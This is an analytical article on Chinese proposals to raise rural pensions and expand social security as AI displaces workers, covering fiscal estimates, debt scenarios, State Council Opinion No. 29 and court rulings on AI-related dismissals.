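Liu Shijin, a former vice president of the Development Research Centre, the State Council's think tank, wants to raise the resident pension to 600 yuan and then to 1,000. In an interview that The East is Read translated as *Liu Shijin Makes a Forceful Case for Raising Rural Pensions* (2026), he estimated that the extra demand would lift GDP growth by 0.8 to 1 percentage point in the year of the increase.

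Raising the basic pension to 1,000 yuan a month could add 0.8 to 1 percentage point to economic growth, but only under generous assumptions. Based on Liu's figures of 180 million pensioners receiving an average of 249 yuan a month, the increase would cost 1.6 trillion yuan a year, or nearly 1.2% of GDP. Pensioners would have to spend roughly 70% to 85% of that money on Chinese goods and services, with nobody else spending less to pay for it. The boost to growth would also happen only once, because paying the same pension the following year would keep demand at its new level without raising it further.

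Another of Liu's figures seems to be wrong. He said that 1 trillion yuan would raise pensions from just over 200 yuan a month to more than 400, but an increase of 200 yuan a month for 180 million people would cost 432 billion yuan a year. Spent in one year, 1 trillion yuan would raise pensions to about 700 yuan a month. Liu may have meant the money to last more than two years.

A similar proposal published by CAOSS (2025), the China Association of Social Security, would raise farmers' pensions to 620 yuan over three years and to 1,000 yuan over the next two. It includes a forecast of 8.3 trillion yuan in new demand over the five years. Based on its figure of 170 million recipients, the extra payments would total about 4.5 trillion yuan if the pension rose in even steps. For the forecast to hold, each extra yuan paid would have to create more than 1.8 yuan of demand, which is optimistic.

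Luo Zhiheng, chief economist at Yuekai Securities, suggested matching the pension to dibao, at about 600 yuan in the countryside and 800 in cities, according to China Daily. The same article cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that five years of rising investment in social security would lower the household saving rate by 0.6 percentage points by 2030. Cai hopes people will save less when they feel secure, and he may be right, but this forecast implies that the change would be slow.

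### Cai's comparison with other countries

Cai argues that China has room to spend more. In his 2025 paper on social security, he compared China with countries whose GDP per person was between $12,000 and $30,000, roughly the range he expects China to move through by 2035. In 2020, Chinese government spending was 33.9% of GDP, or 83.9% of the average for those countries. Social spending was 17.8% of GDP, only 70.9% of their average.

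The averages follow from these figures:

33.9 ÷ 0.839 = 40.4% of GDP for all government spending

17.8 ÷ 0.709 = 25.1% of GDP for social spending

China's gap in social spending was 7.3 percentage points of GDP, or about 10 trillion yuan a year at today's GDP. A pension set at the rural dibao line would cost less than a tenth of that.

Cai says the money should come more from shifting government investment from things to people than from raising total spending. By his own figures, this shift would probably cover little of the gap. Excluding social spending, China spent 16.1% of GDP and the other countries 15.3%. Cutting China's other spending to their average would free only 0.8 points, and the remaining 6.5 would have to come from a larger budget. China could cut below that average, and some public investment takes place outside the official budget, but closing the whole gap would still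 need much more revenue or borrowing. Cai seems to accept part of this, since he said in December 2025 that government spending could take a larger share of GDP, according to He Jueyuan (2025) of *Securities Times*.

The comparison also probably exaggerates the gap. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, many governments spent heavily on emergency support while their economies shrank. China's economy grew that year, which made its spending look smaller as a share of GDP. China was also poorer than every country in the comparison group, and richer countries tend to spend more on welfare. Cai used a simple average, so a small country counted as much as a large one.

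Older populations also need more spending on pensions and health care. Bonthuis and colleagues found that the United States, Canada and Australia spent between 4.0% and 6.7% of GDP on public pensions when their populations were about as old as China's is now. China spends 5.4%, in the middle of that range, so its pension spending is not unusually low. However, very little of it reaches farmers. Government subsidies to pensions were 1.4% of GDP in 2023, and 78% of them went to the employees' scheme.

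### Borrowing against future productivity

Cai proposes that the state expand welfare now and pay for it later out of the output that AI makes possible. He calls this approach "distribute first to help growth". Development economists have usually recommended either growing first and redistributing later, or doing both together.

Cai acknowledges that economists long had good reasons to reject this idea, because governments could spend next year's income this year and fall into populism. But he thinks weak consumer demand now limits China's growth more than a lack of capacity does, so welfare spending can help the economy expand. He also thinks AI makes a large rise in productivity very likely. He describes the borrowing as a debt to later generations, but argues that they would inherit a valuable asset if the money made people healthier, better educated and more productive.

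This argument is stronger for training and schooling than for pensions. A good course can raise a worker's output for years and so help repay the debt. A pension for an 80-year-old farmer is worth paying for other reasons, but it raises output only if it frees younger relatives to work or brings idle factories back into use.

How dangerous the borrowing would be depends mainly on growth. A government's debt, as a share of GDP, changes roughly like this:

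new debt = old debt × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) + new borrowing

Bonthuis and colleagues put China's government debt at 110% of GDP in 2024, including borrowing outside the official budget. Suppose the state borrows an extra 1% of GDP every year for welfare, pays 3% interest and otherwise balances its budget before interest. If the economy grows by 5% a year in money terms, debt falls to about 100% of GDP after ten years. If AI's gains arrive late and growth is only 2%, debt rises to about 132%.

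The extra welfare accounts for only about 10 points of debt in either case. Nearly all the difference between the two cases comes from China's existing debt, which becomes much harder to carry when growth is slow. A moderate pension increase would not cause a debt crisis by itself, but the state might have to cut it when people most needed it. In practice China does not balance its budget, and Bonthuis and colleagues assume that debt will reach 150% of GDP within a decade even without an increase in the resident pension.

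AI could also raise output without producing enough tax revenue. The Beijing Macroeconomic Think Tank's commentary warns that China funds social insurance mainly from wages, while new technology is changing who earns the country's income. If 100 billion yuan moved from wages to company profits, the employees' pension fund could lose up to 24 billion yuan in contributions. Taxing those profits at the standard 25% rate would raise 25 billion yuan, but the 15% rate that many high-technology firms pay would raise only 15 billion. The tax would also go into the general budget, so the government would have to transfer it to the pension fund. If most of AI's gains went to a few lightly taxed firms, the state would not have the income to repay the debt it took on for Cai's plan.

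### Who would pay?

These doubts are common among Chinese economists. In October 2026 the newsletter Sinification previewed a survey of their work that it conducted with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Farquharson reports that they almost unanimously expect AI to severely affect jobs in the near term. Many fear a spiral in which displaced workers spend less, firms sell less, and managers cut costs by replacing more workers. Ageing could make this worse by encouraging automation while limiting demand for services. The survey reviews what economists have written, so it is good evidence of their worries but not of how likely the spiral is. Urban unemployment has not yet risen.

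The economists are unsure how the state would fund either social security or retraining. For social security, they mostly propose raising more from value-added tax (VAT), already a major source of China's revenue. Household consumption is about 40% of GDP, so raising 0.64% of GDP would require a tax of about 1.6% on everything households buy. A pensioner living on 640 yuan a month would pay about 10 yuan in extra tax and still be far better off. A waiter or displaced worker who spends 4,000 yuan a month would pay 64 yuan. VAT would raise the money reliably, but it would take some from the people Cai wants to protect and offset part of the boost to consumption.

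A tax on physical robots would raise little, although it sounds fairer because it would charge firms that replace workers. The South China Morning Post's *China says robots and AI won't lead to "significant" loss of jobs* reported that Cai's academy suggested a robot tax before the 2021–25 plan began. China made 773,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the NDRC. A tax of 10,000 yuan on each would raise 7.7 billion yuan, about a sixth of the cost of a 20-yuan pension rise. It would raise nothing from firms that replace clerks with software.

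The version in the Sinification survey would tax monopoly profits from AI. This is a better target, because a firm that earns far more than it needs to justify an investment should still invest after paying some tax. The economists are still wary of discouraging firms from modernising. Tax officials would also have to separate profits due to AI from those due to a popular product or a well-run factory. A higher tax on all unusually large profits would avoid the need to make that distinction.

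Under Liu's proposal and the CAOSS proposal, the state would instead transfer shares in state-owned firms to the social security funds. At an annual return of 3%, paying for a pension at the rural dibao line would take about 30 trillion yuan of assets. The transfer would not make the state richer, because dividends paid to pensioners could no longer fund the firms' investment or other public spending. Pensions could still be a good use of the money if the firms' investments earned little.

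Another option is to reduce future urban pensions. When an employee retires at 60, officials still divide the balance of their individual account by 139 to set the monthly payment, although people of that age can now expect to live another 260 months. Bonthuis and colleagues estimate that bringing the divisor into line with life expectancy would save between 0.7% and 1.3% of GDP by 2050, more than enough to double the resident pension. It would also noticeably reduce urban pensions relative to wages, and urban workers would surely object.

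Some economists propose shared "skills accounts" for training. If the state, the employer and the worker each paid in 100 yuan a month, a worker would have 18,000 yuan after five years, enough for a substantial course. Someone who lost a job after one year would have only 3,600 yuan. The accounts would also do little for graduates who had never worked or freelancers with no employer, unless the state paid the missing shares. Covering everyone in urban employment would cost the state about 570 billion yuan a year, far more than paying directly for 10 million long courses. The accounts are therefore an expensive way to help displaced workers, though they might encourage other people to train before they lose their jobs.

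### Welfarism, debt and delay

The political objection is that generous benefits encourage idleness. Xi Jinping warned in a 2021 speech on common prosperity that China must not fall into the trap of "welfarism" that supports lazy people. The NDRC's 2026 report uses the standard official formula that the state should do its utmost for people's livelihoods but stay within its means. Cai repeats that formula in his 2025 paper, then argues that a richer country with AI has greater means. He mentions that China could openly declare a "welfare state with Chinese characteristics" as its goal.

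The warning hardly applies to a pension of 640 yuan for people over 60, many of whom spent decades farming. It applies more to benefits for people of working age, but the government already makes some payments without a means test, including a childcare subsidy of 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. According to the NDRC, the subsidy reached more than 30 million children in 2025.

The effect on work also looks small. In the model by Bonthuis and colleagues, doubling the resident pension lowers annual GDP growth by 0.01 percentage points. Gai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *How Rural Pensions Boosted China's Economy*, found that the original rural pension raised GDP because it freed younger people from household duties and let them move to better-paid work. A much larger pension might lead more people in their sixties to stop working, but that could benefit those whose health makes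 farm work hard.

Debt is a more serious objection, especially for local governments. Revenue in the government's two main budgets fell for a second year in 2025 and was 12.65 trillion yuan less than spending, according to a March 2026 research note on China's public finances. That gap is about 9% of GDP. The Ministry of Finance's *Report on the 2025 Budgets and the Draft 2026 Budgets* (2026) lists disruption in world trade, low prices and the property slump as pressures on revenue. Local governments issued 2 trillion yuan of bonds last year to replace hidden debts, and the NDRC admits that some are struggling to balance their budgets.

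The central government is better placed to pay. It already covers the whole national minimum pension in central and western China and half of it in the east, where local governments pay the rest. This year it also plans to borrow 800 billion yuan through special long-term bonds for major construction and security projects, and another 250 billion to subsidise purchases of new cars, appliances and electronics. Spending that 250 billion on pensions instead would raise every resident pension by about 110 yuan a month. Bonds are a poor way to fund a permanent pension, but the government could afford a faster increase if it gave pensions priority.

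One economist in the Sinification survey warns that social security reforms could take ten to twenty years, and that falling prices and weak demand might be entrenched by then. This is a good objection to relying on new tax systems, skills accounts or a gradual move to living wages. A higher pension could reach people within months, because the state already pays the scheme's members every month.

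So far the government has moved slowly. In October 2025, Pekingnology's *China may materially raise pensions for rural residents* predicted a large increase during the 2026–30 plan, citing the economists David Daokui Li and Song Xuetao. The increase in the plan's first year was 20 yuan. At that pace, the minimum pension would take about 24 years to reach today's rural dibao line.

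## Official documents: what the government has adopted

The government has adopted measures close to Cai's proposals for steering AI, training workers and protecting people outside regular employment. It has not adopted a living wage, a non-contributory pension or a larger dibao. The State Council's main text on the subject, Opinion No. 29, gives officials some new duties but mostly encourages firms to act. Courts and arbitrators have been firmer with employers who blame AI for a dismissal.

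### Policies already under way in June

Much of this policy is older than Cai's article. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), dated 21 August and released five days later, is a programme for spreading AI through the economy. In it, the State Council also told officials to expand training in AI skills, assess the risks to jobs and direct resources for innovation towards uses that create work, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*. Hunan province repeated those aims in its own plan that October. The State Council had therefore called for steering the technology ten months before Cai did in *Study Times*.

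On 27 January 2026 the labour ministry announced that it was drafting a document on AI and jobs, as Li Lei (2026) reported in *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*. The ministry also promised rules on the basic rights of platform workers and people working past retirement age, according to China News Service.

The State Council published its five-year employment plan on 17 June, two days before Cai's article. Zou (2026) reports in *China to streamline its employment structure* that the plan treats the mismatch between workers and jobs as the main problem, as Cai does. China Policy's *15th 5-year plan for employment priority strategy* lists targets for 2030, including raising the share of skilled workers from 30% to 35%. Officials dropped the numerical target for new urban jobs, but this matters little because the figure was not very informative.

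Cai wants the government to be primarily responsible for funding training. Under the State Council's plan, however, the market leads, firms do most of the training, and government-subsidised courses are "a useful supplement".

The plan is closer to Cai on algorithms. Officials are to press platforms to make their algorithms more transparent and to protect workers' rights to know the rules, take part in setting them and choose them. A courier might then learn why the fee for a delivery had fallen, though it is unclear how one courier could choose a different formula. The Party and State Council had already issued opinions on couriers, drivers and similar workers, published in April and translated by Sinocism (2026). These opinions aim to make employment practices more standard and to extend Party organisations to the whole group by 2027. Their first detailed section covers political education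 and Party-building, which are not in Cai's proposals.

In July the labour ministry issued a plan for 2026 to 2030 that covers all its responsibilities, though some coverage presented it as a wage blueprint. Alice Li (2026) reports in *China targets wage reform to shield labour market from AI disruptions* that the ministry wants more collective bargaining in private firms, a better way of adjusting minimum wages and research towards a minimum-wage law. According to Yicai, low-paid industries would also negotiate their own minimums. These measures could raise low pay, but none ties pay to what a household needs.

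The pension section departs from Cai's proposal. The ministry will gradually raise the basic pension and suggests larger local increases for the very old. But it also wants stronger incentives to contribute and steadily higher contributions, whereas Cai would stop requiring a contribution record.

The ministry aims to subsidise more than 50 million training places over five years, Xinhua reported. That is about 10 million a year, slightly fewer than in 2025, and not the large expansion Cai wants. The ministry also aims for 40 million new skills certificates.

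CCPIT's *China aims to reemploy 25m by 2030* (2026) describes the plan's goals for reemploying laid-off workers and protecting gig workers from injury. The unemployment insurance target is much less ambitious. Membership would rise from 249 million to 255 million by 2030, while about 475 million people already work in towns and cities. Caixin noted that the plan largely restates recent policy and leaves the details for later.

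### What Opinion No. 29 requires and encourages

The State Council's General Office addressed the Opinion to provincial governments and central ministries. It contains 18 tasks in six areas, but no budget, deadlines or penalties. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) summarises the tasks. A document of this kind instructs officials but gives dismissed workers no right they could enforce in court.

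The first five tasks are about creating jobs. Eastern provinces are to build up the core AI industry, while central and western ones take on data annotation and the manufacture of smart devices. Xinhua cites the recruitment platform Maimai, where new AI-related posts rose by 789% in the first seven months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, probably from a low base.

The next task is to slow the replacement of workers. Officials should give priority to AI where labour is scarce or the work is dangerous, and be cautious about the scope, intensity and pace of its use in labour-intensive industries. A chemical plant might get robots before a garment factory does. But a private garment maker does not normally need official permission to buy software or machines, and by the end of 2025 more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan already used AI. Caution in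 labour-intensive industries also does little to protect office workers such as accountants and programmers.

Risk assessment is a firmer requirement. If an AI project in a field with market-access rules could cause heavy job losses, the officials reviewing it must also assess the employment risk and arrange help for workers who need new posts. In other fields, officials assess the risk as circumstances warrant. A driverless taxi service that needs a licence might fall under the stricter rule, but a company that replaces its call centre with a chatbot probably would not, because no official reviews that decision in advance.

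The State Council did not specify how many job losses count as heavy or tell officials to reject projects that cause them. China Policy quotes the economist Ouyang Jun, who warned that a similar assessment in the June plan could conflict with other policy goals. A city trying to attract an AI company has a reason to find that the risk to jobs is small.

*The buffer period* could help workers more directly, because a firm introducing AI on a large scale would tell affected staff in advance and help them move to other work. But the State Council merely encourages firms to "explore" this, without setting a minimum length or saying who pays. If a firm could replace ten clerks who each cost 8,000 yuan a month, keeping them for three months would cost 240,000 yuan, minus the value of any work they still did. A competitor that dismissed its clerks immediately would save that money. If Cai is right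 about competitive pressure, few firms will volunteer. Yicai described a government plan in May as requiring firms that adopt AI to retrain workers for new posts, so the October wording is weaker.

The Opinion builds on the existing national training campaign. Local governments must match their digital courses closely to demand in the AI field and encourage graduates, rural migrants and unemployed people to enrol. This is narrower than Cai's proposal, since he wants courses to go beyond the use of AI. It is also hard to reconcile with the American finding that workers from jobs exposed to AI gained most by moving into less exposed ones.

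The Opinion says that people who have already lost work to AI should get career advice, training, job leads and help starting a business. It also requires officials to pay unemployment insurance on time and in full to those who qualify. That benefit already exists, so the Opinion gives these workers no new source of income.

The Opinion extends pension coverage through contributory schemes. The state will encourage and support flexible workers in joining the employees' pension, and the July plan would let them join wherever they work, regardless of household registration. A courier who joined could eventually receive far more than the resident scheme pays. But workers without an employer generally have to pay the whole contribution themselves, which is hardest for those with irregular work. Unlike Cai's proposed pension, which would protect workers with gaps in their contribution records,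 this policy relies on workers to keep contributing.

The State Council also wants to expand the pilot that covers platform workers for injuries at work. The pilot had 25.1 million members in January, according to Li Lei. Expanding it would help couriers and drivers who are hurt on the job, but not those who lose orders to machines.

The measures on pay mainly concern skilled workers. Officials are to guide firms towards suitable pay for AI specialists and promote a reference guide to minimum wages for different categories of skilled staff. These minimums are only guidance and would not help a cleaner earning the legal minimum wage.

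The Chinese text uses the word for "encourage" eleven times, including for the buffer period and flexible workers' pensions. Its firmer instructions are mostly to assess, monitor or study. For example, officials must carry out a special survey of AI's effects on jobs and add those risks to their plans for preventing mass unemployment.

### Comparison with Cai's list

| Cai's proposal | Opinion No. 29 | Required or encouraged? | Other recent policy |
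|---|---|---|---|
| Steer AI towards helping workers | Caution in labour-intensive industries; employment risk assessments | Assessment required for some projects | Similar aims in the 2025 "AI+" opinions |
| Much more publicly funded training, with no arbitrary limit | AI courses for graduates, migrants and the unemployed | Courses must fit demand; no amount of funding set | About 10 million subsidised places a year |
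| Job matching with data and algorithms | Included | Task for officials | Also in the June plan |
| Labour institutions able to challenge algorithms | Action against algorithms that cause discrimination or violate privacy | Task for officials, without new inspection powers | Platform workers' rights over algorithmic rules |
| Wider social security for flexible workers | Employees' pension; larger injury pilot | Pension encouraged; pilot expansion a task for officials | No household registration limit on joining the pension |
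| Living wage | Absent | – | Minimum-wage adjustment; research towards a law |
| Non-contributory pension | Absent | – | Gradual increases; stronger incentives to contribute |
| Higher and wider dibao | Absent | – | Other help for families just above the dibao line |
| Corporate responsibility | Investment in public-interest AI and open-source communities | Encouraged | General appeal to firms in the June plan |

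The Opinion is about employment, and Xinhua reported that labour and development officials are to coordinate it. The civil affairs ministry is responsible for dibao, so its omission from the Opinion is only weak evidence that the government has rejected a larger dibao. The omission of a non-contributory pension and a living wage is stronger evidence, because the labour ministry is responsible for pensions and minimum wages. It could have proposed either measure in its five-year plan, but chose smaller changes.

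Other advisers had made proposals similar to Cai's, so the overlap with his list does not show that he influenced the Opinion. In November 2025 *Study Times* published an article by Gong Piming, a researcher at a think tank under China's planning agency, with almost the same title as Cai's. Gong recommended monitoring AI's effect on jobs, subsidising training for displaced workers and improving social security for flexible workers. The sentence in the Opinion closest to Cai's wish to share the gains is about using the "dividends" of AI to protect jobs and improve people's lives. It comes word for word from the employment plan, which was published before his article.

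Drafts that moved towards Cai's proposals after 19 June would be better evidence of influence, as would a record of Cai advising the drafters or an official crediting him with a clause. The evidence would also be stronger if the Opinion contained one of his more distinctive ideas, such as the non-contributory pension. The published documents cannot show whether he influenced officials privately before June or knew what they were planning and wrote accordingly.

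### Court rulings on AI dismissals

Workers with employment contracts already had some protection under the Labour Contract Law. Article 40 lets an employer end a contract if a major change in "objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on new terms. The employer must pay severance and give either 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay. Firms that replaced staff with AI have relied on this article, but they owe twice the normal severance if the dismissal is unlawful.

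In a Beijing case released in December 2025, arbitrators ruled for a worker named Liu, who had entered map data by hand. The company had switched to AI and closed Liu's division. Caixin Global's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) reports that the arbitrators considered the switch a deliberate and predictable business decision, so the company could not shift the risk to Liu.

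In April a Hangzhou court published the case of Zhou, who checked the output of AI models until the models took over his job. The company offered him another post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, then dismissed him when he refused. EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that the court found that the dismissal was unlawful and that the pay cut was too large for the offer to be reasonable.

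These rulings do not ban every dismissal caused by AI. In June, Judge Chen Shiyuan of the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court told *Workers' Daily* that the answer depends on the case. A court must ask whether AI's takeover of that job, in that industry, was unforeseeable, irresistible and beyond the employer's reasonable control. It must also ask whether the job's function has disappeared for good, and whether training or a transfer could have kept the worker employed.

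The employer in Chen's case failed this test. It had abolished the post of a graphic designer named Wei while creating new design posts, and could not prove that it had seriously discussed one of these with him. As AI improves, employers may find it easier to prove that a job has disappeared, but they will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

The Guangzhou company had to pay Wei about 35,000 yuan on top of his severance. That was roughly four months' pay, based on the little over 8,000 yuan it had paid him in place of a month's notice. If software saved the company his whole salary, the company would recover the 35,000 yuan in less than five months. The rulings therefore make hasty replacement more expensive, but not always unprofitable.

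The published cases also leave large gaps in workers' protection. The Labour Contract Law has a separate procedure for larger layoffs, and it permits them on grounds that include major technological innovation. Firms can also replace people by not hiring, which breaches no contract. Freelancers and many platform workers have no employment contract to enforce. Courts and arbitration bodies chose which cases to publish as examples, so these four or five victories don't show how often workers win.

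Enforcement is another weakness. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) quotes the labour scholar Eli Friedman, who said the state lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. He also doubted that China could seek to dominate AI industries and then object when firms used the technology to replace workers. Guang Li, a lawyer specialising in Chinese employment law, thinks the law protects workers more in some respects than German or American law does. Both could be right, because a strong law helps only workers who can pursue a claim through arbitration and perhaps two courts.

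### After the Opinion

The clearest new development since October is another court case, reported on 21 November by the Yantai news site Shuimu. A company must pay a cashier named Kang a further 78,000 yuan. The company had said it abolished Kang's post because its finance software had become smarter. The court found no proof that the software made the cut necessary, and other finance staff were still at work. Before talks began, managers had judged Kang unsuitable for the vacancies, and they then said they would not pursue a transfer. The company's union had objected to the dismissal.

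Kang lost the job in 2024 and the court relied on the Labour Contract Law, so it was not applying the Opinion. But the judge's advice that employers consult staff and try transfers and training closely resembles the buffer period. Employers already have to consult employees they dismiss under article 40, so a useful rule on buffer periods would have to require more, such as several months' paid notice, or an offer of training even when a firm uses another legal ground for layoffs.

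In Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), Wei Qijia, a researcher at a state information centre, suggested regulating job displacement that brings no matching benefit to society. Liu Enzhi of Tsinghua University wanted social security to give affected workers a stable income while they changed jobs, which is close to Cai's view. Zhang Jie of Renmin University told *Beijing Daily* on 3 November that the Opinion aimed to prevent a large short-term shock. He thought China could manage the transition and that people should not exaggerate the danger.

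By early December, no widely reported national rules had set the length of a buffer period or the level of job losses that would trigger a risk assessment. Six weeks is a short time for a document addressed to every province, so the delay does not mean officials are ignoring the Opinion. The labour ministry's draft rules on platform workers' pay, published two weeks before the Opinion, are more specific and could bring in enforceable standards sooner.
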